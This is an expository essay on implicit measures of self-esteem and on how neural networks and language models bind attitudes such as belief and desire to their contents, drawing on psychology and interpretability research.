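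Details of the procedure can affect IRAP scores as well. Maloney and Barnes-Holmes (2018), in *Exploring the Behavioral Dynamics of the Implicit Relational Assessment Procedure*, compared response options that name a relation with options, such as "True" and "False", for judging whether a statement fits. The type of option affected scores when people did the procedure a second time. One of the four kinds of trial was particularly sensitive to the type of option and to which instruction came first. In the 2013 self-esteem study, every student began with the positive instruction. That can't by itself explain why the groups differed, but it makes the scores a poor guide to how good any one student thinks she is.

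Some behavioural psychologists think researchers have misunderstood the procedure's purpose. *The IRAP as a Measure of Implicit Cognition* argues that its developers meant it to assess the strength and probability of verbal relations, but researchers soon treated it as a measure of hidden mental states. *How to Build and How not to Build an Implicit Measure* presents it as an example of how not to design such a test. If "verbal relations" means the ways a person has learned to respond to words, a high score shows how she responds, and we need a further argument to conclude anything about what she has stored.

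### A simpler task

De Houwer, Heider and colleagues (2015), in *The relational responding task*, tried to make relational testing easier. They asked Flemish participants to respond as if they believed that Flemish people were more intelligent than immigrants, and then as if they believed the opposite. Each trial showed a whole sentence, such as "Flemish people are wiser than immigrants", and participants answered "true" or "false" according to the belief they were acting out. The difference in performance between the two parts correlated with how far participants openly endorsed the belief, and with their scores on questionnaires about racism.

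The main practical change is that the keys keep their meaning throughout. *Predicting Behavior With Implicit Measures* explains that this is meant to reduce the number of people who fail. Participants could still forget about truth and learn, for instance, to press left for anything flattering. To keep reminding them what the keys mean, the sentences are mixed with synonyms of "true" and "false", which participants have to classify by their real meaning.

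Psychologists in Rome adapted the task to self-esteem, with sentences such as "I am a valid person", and gave two versions of it to 130 students, all of whom finished. The reliabilities were between .60 and .70, which is modest but better than the IRAPs'. Scores correlated weakly with self-esteem questionnaires and not at all with the Implicit Association Test. In a model that included all three kinds of measure, the new task and the questionnaires each predicted depressive symptoms independently, with coefficients of −.38 and −.37. The Implicit Association Test's coefficient of −.22 was not significant, but that doesn't show that it was reliably weaker than the others.

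In a second experiment, the researchers told some students to present themselves as having high self-esteem. This changed their scores on both fast tests much less than their questionnaire scores. The task therefore seems useful for measuring what people think of themselves when they have reasons to hide it. But it contained no sentences about wanting to be good, so we can't tell from the results whether it distinguishes actual from ideal self-esteem.

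Experiments on body image have compared "I am" with "I want to be". In a study by Niclas Heider and colleagues (2018), described by De Houwer and colleagues, people who were satisfied with their bodies differed from people who weren't on sentences such as "I am thin", but not on sentences such as "I want to be thin". The questionnaires completed by the students in Ghent showed a similar pattern, with the groups differing in what they thought they were but hardly at all in what they wanted. However, the earlier *Implicit beliefs about ideal body image* reported that implicit beliefs about the ideal predicted dissatisfaction. Wanting to be thin also isn't quite like wanting to be good, since almost everyone will say they want to be good, and a measure of that wish would therefore hardly distinguish between people.

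### Whether the tests measure self-esteem

The puzzle about depression assumes that the older tests measure how people evaluate themselves. Falk, Heine and colleagues doubt this in *Are Implicit Self-Esteem Measures Valid for Assessing Individual and Cultural Differences?* They gave several tests to 107 Euro-Canadian, 187 Asian-Canadian and 112 Japanese students. These included three variants of the Implicit Association Test, a test of how much people like the numbers in their own birthdays, and a test in which the students described themselves while remembering an eight-digit number.

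If these tests all measured implicit self-esteem, people who scored high on one should tend to score high on the others. Yet the average correlation between the tests was .005 among Euro-Canadians, .002 among Asian-Canadians and −.02 among Japanese. For questionnaires, the averages were .49, .50 and .41. One pair of implicit scores had a strong negative correlation, but leaving it out would raise the Euro-Canadian average only to about .03. Questionnaires also predicted other things much better, including how friends rated the participants. A second study, with 582 Americans, led to the same conclusion, even when the researchers first prompted some participants to think about themselves in a particular way.

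Falk and colleagues conclude that the tests are not valid for comparing individuals or cultures. They also speculate that people may form no implicit associations with themselves, because people mostly experience themselves as the one who perceives and acts, not as an object to be evaluated. This resembles Perry's view that someone reaching for a cup of coffee needn't represent himself. But a simpler explanation is that the tests are poor. Most require very fast responses, and some compare the self with a best friend, so a person who adores her friend gets a low score.

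If the tests don't measure self-esteem, equal scores don't show that depressed people implicitly like themselves, and there is no need to explain those scores by a wish to be good. The scores may also not be equal. A 2010 meta-analysis by Wendy Phillips and others, cited by De Houwer and colleagues, found that more depressed people tend to have lower implicit self-esteem. In the 2014 study, dysphoric students scored lower on the association test by about a fifth of a standard deviation. If that is the true difference, a study with 64 students has only about a one in eight chance of detecting it.

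The association test's reliability of .96 doesn't remove the doubt, because a test can measure the wrong thing consistently. That reliability is also unusually high. *Effects of Cyberball on cognitive vulnerability for suicide in youth* cites a meta-analysis in which the averages were .80 for agreement within a test and .50 for agreement between occasions. At .50, many people who score above average one week will score below average the next.

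The IRAP has these problems too. Hussey (2023) examined whether the samples in published IRAP studies were large enough to detect a correlation of .20, the average effect in psychological research. A study with 64 participants would detect one about 35 per cent of the time. A 2015 meta-analysis seemed to show that the IRAP predicts clinical outcomes well, but Hussey (2025), in *Error Report #3*, lists several apparent errors in it. The journal declined his request for an integrity investigation, and instead had his critique peer-reviewed and published it. *A Decade On* (2024), a response in the same debate, also discusses the meta-analysis's limitations.

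### Creatures that stop a scream

Researchers can avoid some of these difficulties by studying how people evaluate someone or something new. Nobody knows exactly what Ruth has learned about herself over forty years, but an experimenter can control everything participants learn about an invented creature. Tal Moran and Yoav Bar-Anan (2013) showed participants four families of cartoon creatures. One family started pleasant music, one stopped the music, one started an unpleasant scream and one stopped the scream. A creature that stops a scream appears together with something bad but does something good. A plain link between the creature and the scream should therefore make participants dislike it, while a belief that the creature stops the scream should make them like it.

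On the Implicit Association Test, people preferred creatures that stopped the music to creatures that stopped the scream, as one would expect if they had only linked each creature with its sound. In a later experiment with Brian Nosek, Moran and Bar-Anan asked some participants to keep track of which sound went with which creature, and others to notice whether each creature did something good or bad. The first group's quick evaluations followed the sounds, although they remembered which creatures had stopped them. The second group tended to show the reverse preference, favoring creatures that stopped the scream over those that stopped the music.

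An associationist can answer that the second group linked each creature with the end of a scream instead of the scream itself. Karoline Bading and colleagues (2019) tested this by changing only the test, not the learning. Participants compared a creature that started the music with one that stopped it. Both had appeared with music, so participants who had stored only a link between creature and music should have had no preference, yet they preferred the creature that started it. Participants must therefore have stored something about the relation during learning, even though the original test didn't detect it. This is stronger evidence than the IRAP provides, because the test didn't supply the relation in a sentence.

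The experiment suggests that an Implicit Association Test of self-esteem can miss a relation that people remember. A student may get the same score whether she thinks she is good or wants to be good, even though she remembers very well which is true of her.

Other relations can also affect quick evaluations. *When People Co-occur with Good or Bad Events* describes "graded" effects, in which participants' evaluations of a man changed more when they believed that he caused good or bad events than when they believed that he merely predicted them. In *Implicit Evaluations Reflect Causal Information*, Kurdi, Morris and Cushman (2019) reached a similar conclusion about causes in a study where 1,082 people watched various stimuli activate a machine.

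But pairing alone often still affects evaluations. Xiaoqing Hu and colleagues told participants that invented medicines either caused or prevented certain health conditions. Participants who learned about only one of these relations quickly came to prefer medicines paired with good conditions, even when the medicines prevented those conditions. Participants who learned about both relations instead preferred the preventive medicines that were paired with bad conditions. Having to tell the two relations apart may have made people pay attention to them, but the experiments also differed in when participants received the information, so the cause isn't certain.

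Even considered opinions can show traces of pairing. In another experiment by Moran and colleagues, participants liked characters who gave puppies more than characters who gave cockroaches, and liked characters who took away cockroaches more than characters who took away puppies, but the second difference was smaller. A simple association with cockroaches would explain this if it partly offset the belief that the character removes them. The result could also be explained by a second belief, that the character keeps turning up with cockroaches, or by a few participants not paying attention to who gave and who took.

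The best evidence for a link that ignores relations may be an experiment by Tina Langer and colleagues (2009). Participants learned that certain people liked or disliked certain strangers. They found a stranger more appealing if a nasty person disliked that stranger. Langer's team then changed participants' opinions of some of those people, for example by describing good things that the nasty ones had done. Opinions of the strangers changed in the same direction, whether those people had liked or disliked them. If participants had been reasoning from the relation, a stranger disliked by someone they had come to admire should have become less appealing. But the experiment was small, and De Houwer and colleagues know of no replication. They suggest that participants had lost track of so many facts.

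A 2023 meta-analysis combined 660 effects from experiments with 23,255 adults in which the relation and the pairing could conflict. On average, the relation had more influence than the pairing, by 0.97 standard deviations for considered evaluations and 0.27 for quick ones. The prediction interval for a new experiment on quick evaluations ran from −0.46 to 1.00, so pairing may well have more influence in some circumstances. These results are hard to reconcile with the view that quick evaluations come only from plain links. They are compatible with a mind that stores both relations and links, and also with one that stores only relations but doesn't always use them.

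Being good would be harder to distinguish from wanting to be good with this method. Starting a scream and stopping it have opposite implications, so people's preferences show which relation they used. "She is good" and "she wants to be good" are both favourable descriptions. In an experiment by Sabine Förderer and Christian Unkelbach, participants preferred men who loathed snakes to men who loathed puppies, so people consider someone's attitudes when they evaluate him. By the same reasoning, a stranger who wants to be good should make a good impression, and a favourable quick evaluation of her wouldn't show whether participants had remembered that she wants to be good rather than that she is good.

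## How a neural network can bind an attitude to its content

Researchers can't look inside Ruth's memory to check whether her belief that she is good shares a part with her desire to be good, but they can do a similar check on an artificial neural network, a system of simple units joined by weighted connections. They can read every number inside it, change some of them and see how its behaviour changes. The network may not work as a brain does, but studying it can show whether a system can have reusable parts and binding without anyone building inner sentences into it.

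### Adding and multiplying

Networks represent things with lists of numbers, called vectors. Suppose that a tiny network has two units for attitudes and two more for properties:

- am = (1, 0) and want = (0, 1)
- good = (1, 0) and rich = (0, 1)

Here "am" stands for believing that one has a property, and "want" for wanting to have it. The vectors for "am" and "good" contain the same numbers but belong to different units, so the network doesn't confuse them. To represent a thought, it can activate an attitude and a property together. With the attitude before the semicolon and the property after it, Ruth's two thoughts are:

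- I am good: (1, 0; 1, 0)
- I want to be good: (0, 1; 1, 0)

These vectors have different attitude halves but the same property half, much as the two-attitudes analysis would suggest. Nothing has to join the halves, because only one attitude and one property are active.

Now suppose the network has to hold two thoughts at once, and does so by adding their vectors:

- I am good and want to be rich: (1, 0; 1, 0) + (0, 1; 0, 1) = (1, 1; 1, 1)
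- I am rich and want to be good: (1, 0; 0, 1) + (0, 1; 1, 0) = (1, 1; 1, 1)

The results are identical, so a woman who believes she is good and wants to be rich would be in the same state as a woman who believes she is rich and wants to be good.

Multiplication solves the problem. The *outer product* of two vectors multiplies each number in the first by each number in the second and arranges the results in a matrix, here with a row for each attitude unit and a column for each property unit. The outer product of "am" and "good" is [[1,0],[0,0]], where the inner brackets are the rows. Adding two such products gives:

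- I am good and want to be rich: [[1,0],[0,0]] + [[0,0],[0,1]] = [[1,0],[0,1]]
- I am rich and want to be good: [[0,1],[0,0]] + [[0,0],[1,0]] = [[0,1],[1,0]]

To find out what Ruth takes herself to be, the network multiplies the matrix by the vector for "am". In the first case this gives

1 × (1, 0) + 0 × (0, 1) = (1, 0),

which is "good". Multiplying by "want" gives (0, 1), which is "rich". In the second case the answers change places. With these vectors, the two rows work like Schiffer's belief box and desire box.

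Real networks rarely reserve a unit for each attitude, so the vectors for "am" and "want" are likely to overlap. If "want" were (0.6, 0.8), the matrix for "I am good and want to be rich" would be [[1,0.6],[0,0.8]]. Multiplying it by "am" would give (1, 0.6), which is "good" with some "rich" mixed in. Ruth's wish to be rich would be partly read as a belief that she already is. The answer is still closer to "good" than to "rich", so a further step could correct it, but with many overlapping thoughts the errors would add up.

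A mind that holds only one belief or desire at a time can use a label to mark which attitude it is. It needs binding only when it holds several at once, so the contrast between "I am good" and "I want to be good" is weak evidence for binding on its own. Better evidence is that someone like Ruth can obviously believe she is good and want to be rich without confusing this with believing she is rich and wanting to be good.

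### Whether the parts are really there

In 1988, Fodor and Pylyshyn argued that a neural network either fails to capture the systematicity and productivity of thought or captures them only by implementing a classical symbolic machine. In the second case, the symbols would explain the thinking and the network would just be the hardware.

In *Tensor Product Variable Binding and the Representation of Symbolic Structures in Connectionist Systems* (1990), the cognitive scientist Paul Smolensky tried to escape both horns with *tensor products*, of which the outer product is the simplest kind. A structure has roles and things that fill them. The network multiplies each filler by its role and adds the results, as in the example above, where "am" and "want" are roles and "good" and "rich" are fillers. Further multiplication can place one structure inside another. The network can use the resulting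 structure, so the method avoids the first horn. Smolensky hoped that it also avoided the second, because the network only multiplies and adds numbers and never moves a symbol from one place to another.

Fodor and Brian McLaughlin replied in *Connectionism and the Problem of Systematicity* (1990) that a tensor product doesn't contain its parts in the way that a sentence does. Whenever a classical machine stores GOOD(SELF), it also stores a copy of GOOD, which can have effects of its own. When a network stores the matrix [[1,0],[0,1]], the vector for "good" need not be active anywhere. A mathematician can recover that vector from the matrix, but on Fodor and McLaughlin's view a vector that isn't there can't cause anything, and the individual units produce all the effects.

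This objection seems too strong. Adding [[0,0],[1,−1]] to the matrix replaces "rich" with "good" in the "want" row and leaves the "am" row unchanged. The network will then give a different answer about what Ruth wants and the same answer about what she is. If a cause is something that makes a difference when changed, what Ruth wants is a cause here, even though it consists of several numbers. Fodor and McLaughlin could insist that we changed numbers and not a symbol, but then the dispute is partly about what counts as a part.

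The toy example can't settle whether thoughts are built from parts, though, because each of its four numbers stands for one whole thought. The top left number is 1 when Ruth thinks that she is good, and it represents nothing else. A critic could therefore describe the matrix as four unstructured flags arranged in a square. That description is less plausible when the vectors overlap, because each number then contributes to several thoughts.

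Fodor and McLaughlin also objected that Smolensky had shown only that a network *can* be systematic. Someone could just as easily build a network that can represent "I am good" but not "I want to be good". If people who can think one of these thoughts can nearly always think the other, a theory should explain why, and the availability of tensor products doesn't explain it. A defender of networks could answer that learning makes them systematic, which researchers can test by training some.

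### Matching labels

A language model is a neural network trained to predict the next word, or part of a word, in a text. Most current models are transformers, which keep a separate vector for each word and update it through a series of layers. A mechanism called attention copies information from earlier words to later ones. These separate vectors give a transformer another way to bind an attitude to its content.

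Feng and Steinhardt (2023), in *How do Language Models Bind Entities in Context?*, gave models short texts which placed, for example, Alice in the French capital and Bob in the Thai one without naming either city, and then asked where one of the people lived. They found that the models add a label to each name and the same label to the matching country. Roughly,

vector at "Thailand" = vector for Thailand + vector for the second label.

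To answer a question about Bob, a model finds the country whose label matches his. Adding failed in the toy example but works here because "Thailand" and "France" have separate vectors. If the model added everything into one vector, that vector would again not show which label went with which country.

To test this, the researchers estimated the difference between the first and second labels and used it to swap the labels on the two countries. Before the swap, a version of the LLaMA model with 30 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network) answered at least 99 per cent of the questions correctly. Afterwards, it gave the original answer at most 3 per cent of the time, because it now placed Alice in Thailand and Bob in France. Swapping the labels on the names had the same effect, and swapping both sets restored the original answers. Random changes of the same size made almost no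 difference.

These labels differ from the symbols in a classical program because they lie on a continuous scale, and when two labels are close together the model starts to guess. Feng and Steinhardt also found one kind of question for which a model used a different binding mechanism. *Mixing Mechanisms* (2025) found that binding by an item's position in the text works well at the beginning and the end but becomes unreliable in the middle. Across nine models and ten tasks, models also used two other methods, one of which finds the bound item through its partner.

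A matching label also records only that Bob and Thailand belong together. It doesn't record the relation between them, "lives in", which was the same for everyone in the text. To tell "Ruth is good" from "Ruth wants to be good", a model needs to record the relation as well as the pair.

### Learning to bind

Wu, Geiger and Millière (2025), in *How Do Transformers Learn Variable Binding in Symbolic Programs?*, studied how a small transformer learned to bind variables to their values. They trained it on hundreds of thousands of short programs with lines such as "k = 2", "j = k" and "w = j", and asked it for the value of one letter. To find the value of w, it had to follow the chain from w to j to k to 2 and ignore other chains in the program. The longest chains had four steps.

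The network went through three phases:

1. It learned that the answer was a number, but guessed which one and was right about 12 per cent of the time.
2. It learned to pick the number on the first or second line, which raised its accuracy to 56 per cent because longer chains tended to start there.
3. It learned to follow the chains, and its accuracy on new programs rose above 99.9 per cent.

To see how the final network worked, Wu and colleagues looked for the parts of its vectors that held numbers and the parts that held letters. They replaced each part with the corresponding part from another program. The network's answers changed as predicted in 92 per cent of cases for numbers and 87 per cent for letters. So the network had learned separate, replaceable parts for values and variables, although nobody had built them in.

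This is a good answer to anyone who thinks networks need a symbolic design to bind. It is a weaker answer to Fodor and McLaughlin's second objection. With the same architecture, the network spent a long time in the second phase, where it got more than half of the answers right without following chains. Even after learning the general method, it kept the first-line shortcut and used the general method only where the shortcut failed. A classical interpreter for such programs wouldn't have this kind of shortcut. The network became systematic because its training rewarded systematicity, and human thought might be systematic for a similar reason.

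Researchers still disagree about how far networks can extend what they learn to new combinations. They test this with artificial languages in which they control what a network sees. For example, a word may occur only as the subject of a sentence in training and then as the object in the test. Millière and Buckner report that standard transformers are nearly perfect at putting known words into familiar structures but fail almost completely at building new structures, such as longer chains of prepositional phrases than they saw in training. Later work traced some of these failures to quirks of the tests, and transformers improved when researchers removed those quirks.

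In 2023, Brenden Lake and Marco Baroni trained a transformer on a long series of small made-up languages, so that it learned to work out the rules of a new one from a few examples. It matched people's accuracy and made some of the same mistakes. Critics found that it still failed on simple variations, such as more repetitions than its training had included. These failures count against networks if the standard is perfect systematicity, but people don't meet that standard either.

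### A slot and a router

The research closest to Ruth's two thoughts concerns how language models distinguish what someone believes from what is true. In *Belief-reality separation lives in routing over a shared value slot*, Steele, Wen and Han (2026) gave models texts such as "Anna believes the cup is blue. In reality the cup is red." and asked either what colour Anna thinks the cup is or what colour it actually is. The models can answer both questions, so they must somehow distinguish the believed colour from the actual one.

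Steele and colleagues used a method that compares two runs of a model, say one that answers "blue" and one that answers "red". The method searches for a small part of the model's vectors that changes the first answer to "red" when copied from the second run into the first, with everything else left alone. They applied it in two places.

The first was the word that gives the colour. The researchers found the part that controlled answers about what Anna believed, and then used it on questions about reality. There it kept 89 to 95 per cent of its original effect in the paper's headline figures. (For a model called OLMo-2, the figures for the two directions were 89 and 85 per cent.) A random part of the same size had about 3 per cent of the effect. The researchers therefore call this part a *slot*. It holds a colour in the same format whether Anna believes the cup is that colour or it really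 is.

The second place was the end of the question, where the researchers copied in a small part from a text about a different object in a third colour. When that text was about a belief, the part made the models switch from the cup's real colour to the colour Anna believed it to be, in every case. A part from a text about reality did the reverse. The parts did not carry a colour themselves, or the models would have answered with the third one. The researchers call these parts *routers*, because they select which of the two colours the model reads out.

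The belief router and the reality router are largely separate. Neither could perform more than 28 per cent of the other's function in any model. The models also depend on them in normal use. Removing the belief router from OLMo-2 reduced its correct answers about Anna's belief from 96 per cent to zero, while removing a random part made almost no difference.

The network reads a property out of the matrix in a similar way, multiplying the same matrix by "am" or "want", depending on the question. The slot also resembles the shared content in the two-attitudes analysis.

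But the router can only find the right colour if the model has recorded which colour goes with Anna's belief, and the slot doesn't record this. In one of the models, a *probe*, a simple program trained to read information from a network's vectors, could tell without error from the vector at the colour word whether the colour was the believed one or the real one. This shows that the vector contains the information, but not that the model uses it. The experiments therefore locate the content and the selection better than they locate the binding that links them.

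The slot holds inferred beliefs as well as stated ones. In some texts, Anna paints a cup blue, Ben paints it red, and Carol sees only Anna do it, so the model has to infer that Carol thinks the cup is blue. The part of the model that controlled stated beliefs also controlled these inferred ones, with 74 to 97 per cent of its original effect in models without further training to follow instructions. When the researchers changed whom Carol saw, the model's answer changed in about 99 per cent of cases. A defender of the language of thought would expect stated and inferred beliefs to share a format, since either can then serve as a premise.

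The study has several limits. It used simple, repetitive sentences, nearly all about colours, although materials gave a similar result in one model. It looked inside open models with 7 to 14 billion parameters, much smaller than the leading commercial ones. The smaller of these models often failed to answer both kinds of question reliably enough for the test, but the largest passed on all five samples. All the beliefs belonged to characters in a text. The sentence "Anna believes the cup is blue" gives the model a belief to attribute to Anna, as Ruth attributes beliefs to her brother, not a belief of its own.

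The study also did not include desires. A belief and reality both concern how things are, so the question "What colour is the cup?" can apply to both. But if Anna wants the cup to be blue, we don't learn what colour it is or what colour she thinks it is. The study does not show whether "blue" would go into the same slot and a third router would select it, though that would be natural to expect. An experiment could use texts such as "Ruth is rich and wants to be good" and "Ruth is good and wants to be rich", and check whether the same part holds "good" in both.

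### Dreams, paintings and the past

A companion paper by the same researchers, *One mechanism for many mental spaces* (2026), tests nine kinds of context in which something can differ from how it is now. They include beliefs, paintings, dreams, films, the past and hypothetical situations, but again not desires. In three models with about 3 billion parameters each, a part that selected the colour in a hypothetical situation ("if things were different, the flower would be white") also selected colours in beliefs and in the past. On a scale where 0 is the effect of a random part and 1 is the effect on the original context, transfer averaged 0.73, 0.89 and 0.71. The researchers had set 0.7 in advance as the threshold for a shared mechanism, so two of the models only just passed.

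Beliefs were no more separate from hypothetical situations than from the other contexts. If wanting works the same way, a network may not need special machinery for attitudes. What Ruth wants would be one more situation that differs from reality, like a scene in a painting. In one exception that makes this less certain, even capable models tended to confuse "X might believe the cup is blue" with what X actually believed, and gave between 40 and 96 per cent of their probability to the actual colour. Wanting something also leaves open whether it is so, and models might make a similar mistake with wants.

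The paper also examines contexts nested inside other contexts. When a text describes what Alice *used to* believe, the models store the colour in the same slot as her present belief, with 90 per cent transfer, but select it with a new router that has no effect on her present belief. They handle a painting inside a belief in the same way. "I believe that I want to be good" is nested like this, and labelled links needed an extra node to represent it. The researchers leave open whether the new router combines a part for the past with a part for belief. If it doesn't, the router is more like the state beta in the imaginary organism with two detectors, which meant "P and Q" without containing the state for P.

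Another result in the paper fits poorly with the view that a belief is a single inner sentence. The researchers gave a model called Qwen the rule that blue and green things go to Anna and red and brown things go to Ben. Changing one part of its vectors always changed the colour it reported but never the person it sent the thing to. Changing another part always changed the person, but changed the reported colour only 32 per cent of the time. The separation was weaker in a second model, where changing the reported colour also changed the person about half the time.

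Ruth's reasoning about promises relied on the same symbol GOOD in her desire and in her general belief. If a mind were built like Qwen, changing what it said about Ruth's goodness could leave its conclusions about her promises unchanged. That would fit Helen, who says she is good and lives as if she were not. But the test used only one sorting rule, and both parts of the vector depended on a colour the model had read in the same sentence.

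### "I believe that p" and "p"

Researchers can also test whether a model distinguishes belief from fact by asking it questions, without access to its vectors. Suppose Ruth tells a model, "I believe that 91 is a prime number. Do I believe that 91 is a prime number?" The correct answer is yes. A model that answers "No, because 91 is 7 times 13" has answered whether 91 is prime instead of whether Ruth believes it is.

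*Belief in the Machine* (Suzgun, Gur and colleagues, 2024) found that models were right on 80.7 per cent of such tasks about other people's beliefs, but on only 54.4 per cent of those about the speaker's. A larger version of the study, *Language models cannot reliably distinguish belief from knowledge and fact* (November 2025), put 13,000 questions to 24 models, including versions of ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and DeepSeek (NDTV, *Stanford Study Claims AI Chatbots Struggle To Distinguish Between Beliefs And Facts*). GPT-4o acknowledged the speaker's belief 98.2 per cent of the time when it was true, but only 64.4 per cent of the time when it was false. DeepSeek R1's rate fell from over 90 per cent to 14.4 per cent.

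The newer models in the study were right 95 per cent of the time about other people's false beliefs, but only 62.6 per cent of the time about the speaker's. GPT-4o also made no errors in Steele and colleagues' test of what Carol thinks after seeing only one of two people paint a cup. Models that can do this have some way of representing a belief separately from the facts, so their trouble with "I believe" may come from the training that turns a language model into an assistant, which encourages it to correct users' mistakes. If so, a model could represent Ruth's belief about 91 correctly and still answer the wrong question.

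Developers have since replaced the models in the 2025 study, so its percentages are a poor guide to current ones. The companion paper has newer results on a related task. GPT-4.1 and versions of Claude, Gemini and Llama read about eight objects, each with one colour in reality and another in a painting, and answered questions about all sixteen colours without mixing them up. When they had to infer the painted colours from a rule, the larger models were still right at least 90 per cent of the time, while a small version of Llama was right 31 per cent of the time. By this measure, large models are good at binding information stated in a text, and smaller ones have more trouble with inference.

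### In the prompt and in the weights

If a prompt describes Bob as living in the capital of Thailand, a model needs two kinds of storage to output that he lives in Bangkok. It binds Bob to Thailand in its *activations*, the numbers it computes for this text. The fact that Bangkok is the capital comes from its *weights*, the connection strengths that are set in training and stay the same from one text to the next.

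Feng and Steinhardt's labels, the slot and the routers are all in the activations. They are more like the object files people use to track moving shapes for a few seconds than like Ruth's opinion of herself, which has lasted for years. Even if a model can answer questions about Ruth after reading that she is good and wants to be rich, we can't infer from this how it would store the same facts when the text isn't in its input.

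The matrix [[1,0],[0,1]] can represent a passing state of the network, if its numbers are the activities of four units, or a lasting memory, if they are the strengths of four connections from the attitude units to the property units. In the second case, activating "am" will activate "good" and activating "want" will activate "rich". An associationist could fairly call these connections associations. But unlike a plain link between "self" and "good", they start from the attitude, so they distinguish what Ruth is from what she wants to be.

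Researchers could test whether language models store attitudes like this by training one on many sentences such as "Ruth is good and wants to be rich", each about a different person. They could then prompt it with questions about these people, without repeating the sentences, and change parts of the weights to see whether its answers about what someone is and what she wants to be can change independently.

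## Whether language models hold structured beliefs about themselves

Anna, who believed that a cup was blue, gave language models someone else's belief to keep track of. Chatbots also print sentences about themselves, such as "I am a helpful assistant" and "I want to be helpful", which look like Ruth's two thoughts. These sentences have parts, as English sentences do. But a recording of Ruth's voice can also produce the sentence "I am good", and the recording believes nothing. To show that a model has a structured belief about itself, researchers would have to find three things inside it:

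- a state that stands for the model as itself, and not only for a system with a certain name
- a property, or an attitude such as wanting, bound to that state, so that one can change while the other stays the same
- effects of the combination on what the model does, beyond repeating the sentence

Suppose a model represents itself as careful and a second assistant as fast. If researchers swapped the two properties inside the model, and it then gave tasks that need care to the other assistant, that would be strong evidence of all three.

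### Reading attitudes from mechanisms

In *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, Chalmers (2025) sets out a programme for finding attitudes in AI systems. He argues that finding concepts isn't enough, because a system in which the concepts KILL and HUMANS are both active might be representing "kill humans" or "don't kill humans". Finding the proposition isn't enough either, because a system that represents an earthquake may believe that one has happened or have one as its goal. Researchers therefore also need to identify the attitude, and Chalmers wants them to do this from the system's internal mechanisms.

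His long-term aim is a *thought log*, a running list of a system's attitudes. A chess program's log might contain the goal of winning, the judgment (with 80 per cent confidence) that moving the queen to f8 will win, and then the goal of making that move. A log of Ruth's mind could list "I am good" once as a judgment and once as a goal, as in the two-attitudes analysis.

Existing methods can produce some entries. Researchers trained a network on lists of moves in the board game Othello, without giving it the rules or a picture of the board. *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (Goldstein and Levinstein, 2026) reports that probes could still read the state of each square from the network's activity, with an error rate of 1.7 per cent. When researchers changed the activity for a black piece on one square to that for a white piece, the network chose moves that suited a white piece. Feng and colleagues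 (2024) obtained entries such as LivesIn(Greg, Italy) by using the labels that bind names to countries. They used one probe for names, one for countries and a third to detect which name and country belong together.

Another method is to edit what a model has learned. Researchers changed a model called GPT-J so that it placed the Eiffel Tower in Rome, and its advice for seeing the tower was then to fly to Rome. But it did not complete "Rome has a tower called" with the Eiffel Tower. If a belief consists of reusable parts, we would expect the model to retrieve it starting from either the tower or Rome, so the edit may have changed something more like a one-way link from the tower to Rome.

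As Chalmers notes, it isn't obvious how to extend these methods from beliefs to goals. To train a probe, researchers need cases where they already know the answer. They know which pieces are on an Othello board, but they have no independent record of what a model wants. Even a complete log of a model's attitudes would not show whether those attitudes are built from parts. Chalmers says that his programme doesn't require a language of thought, and that even a thermostat has a goal in a loose sense. Only methods that find separate parts, like the three probes, bear on whether "I am good" has parts.

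In *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (2024), Daniel Herrmann and Benjamin Levinstein propose four conditions for belief: accuracy, coherence, uniformity and use. Roughly, an internal state that represents statements as true should be right about matters the model could be expected to know, and should not represent both a statement and its denial as true. It should also work the same way across subjects, and the model should use it to produce its answers.

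Accuracy is the hardest condition to apply to "I am good", because people don't agree on what would make a language model good. "I am good at long division" would be easier to check. Accuracy also doesn't suit desires, which can be genuine without being satisfied. None of the four conditions requires a belief to have parts, since a model could mark a whole statement as true without representing its subject and its property separately.

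*Can we propositionally interpret AI Agents?*, a short conference abstract, argues that thought logging faces the same problem as interpreting Ruth's preferences. More than one set of beliefs and desires may fit an agent, even when the interpreter also considers the agent's internal organisation, so the log's contents would depend partly on the interpreter's choices.

The objection is strongest when the interpreter has only behaviour to go on. Chalmers also lets her use the network's weights, activity and training history, and she can test what a state does by changing it. This evidence may rule out many rival interpretations, but probably not all. For example, a state that makes a model avoid harmful answers may be a desire to be harmless or a belief that its developers require harmlessness. To distinguish these, the interpreter would need a situation in which they lead to different behaviour.

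### One number behind sixteen answers

Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, tested the interpretationist idea that something has beliefs if attributing them predicts what it does. They used three kinds of uncertain question: whether a patient has chronic kidney disease, whether a player in the party game Werewolf is secretly the werewolf, and which of two conditions in a social science experiment produced the higher average. There were 500 cases of each kind, and they gave models 16 different prompts for each case. Some prompts asked for a probability. Others asked for a decision, sometimes with the payoffs of a bet or a rule about how likely something had to be before the model should act on it.

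The researchers then assumed that a single number, z, represented the model's degree of belief in each case. They estimated z from its responses to some of the prompts and used it to predict the others. For a decision with threshold τ, one version of their formula is

logit P(act) = α + β[logit(z) − logit(τ)],

where P(act) is the probability that the model acts, and logit(x) is the natural logarithm of x/(1 − x). The constants α and β describe how the model turns beliefs into decisions. Suppose that α is 0, β is 2 and the instruction is to test a patient if the chance of disease is above one third. A model with a degree of belief of 0.5 would then order the test 80 per cent of the time, and a model with a degree of belief of 0.2 would order it 20 per cent of the time. A larger β would make the change at the threshold sharper.

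For the most capable models, the predictions put 80 to 95 per cent of cases in the right order and explained 60 to 90 per cent of the variation in responses. They were also accurate for a kind of question the researchers had left out when fitting the formula. Less capable models were much harder to predict. Giving each case two numbers instead of one did not detectably improve the predictions.

This is good evidence that the idea of belief helps predict what these models do, but it doesn't require any inner structure. A single score for general ability may predict a student's marks in 16 exams, although her brain doesn't contain that score. Similarly, a model might store z and use it for every answer, or it might work out each answer afresh from the same patient's record. Even if it stored z, that number would have no separate parts for the patient and the disease.

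None of the questions was about the model itself. Researchers could use the same method with questions about what the model is like and what it wants to be like. If one number predicted both sets of answers, the model's behaviour would give no reason to attribute two attitudes to it. If predicting them took two numbers, the model would have some way of distinguishing being from wanting, but this could be a pair of states with no internal structure.

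### A preference for "me"

Mahzarin Banaji, who helped develop the associative theory of self-esteem, has since looked for a similar effect in language models. In *Extreme Self-Preference in Language Models*, Lehr, Cipperman and Banaji (2025) gave models a list of good words such as "love" and bad words such as "hate", and asked them to write one of two names, such as "GPT" or "Gemini", after each. On their public websites, GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4 gave 87 to 98 per cent of the possible self-favouring answers, pairing their own names with good words and their rivals' with bad ones.

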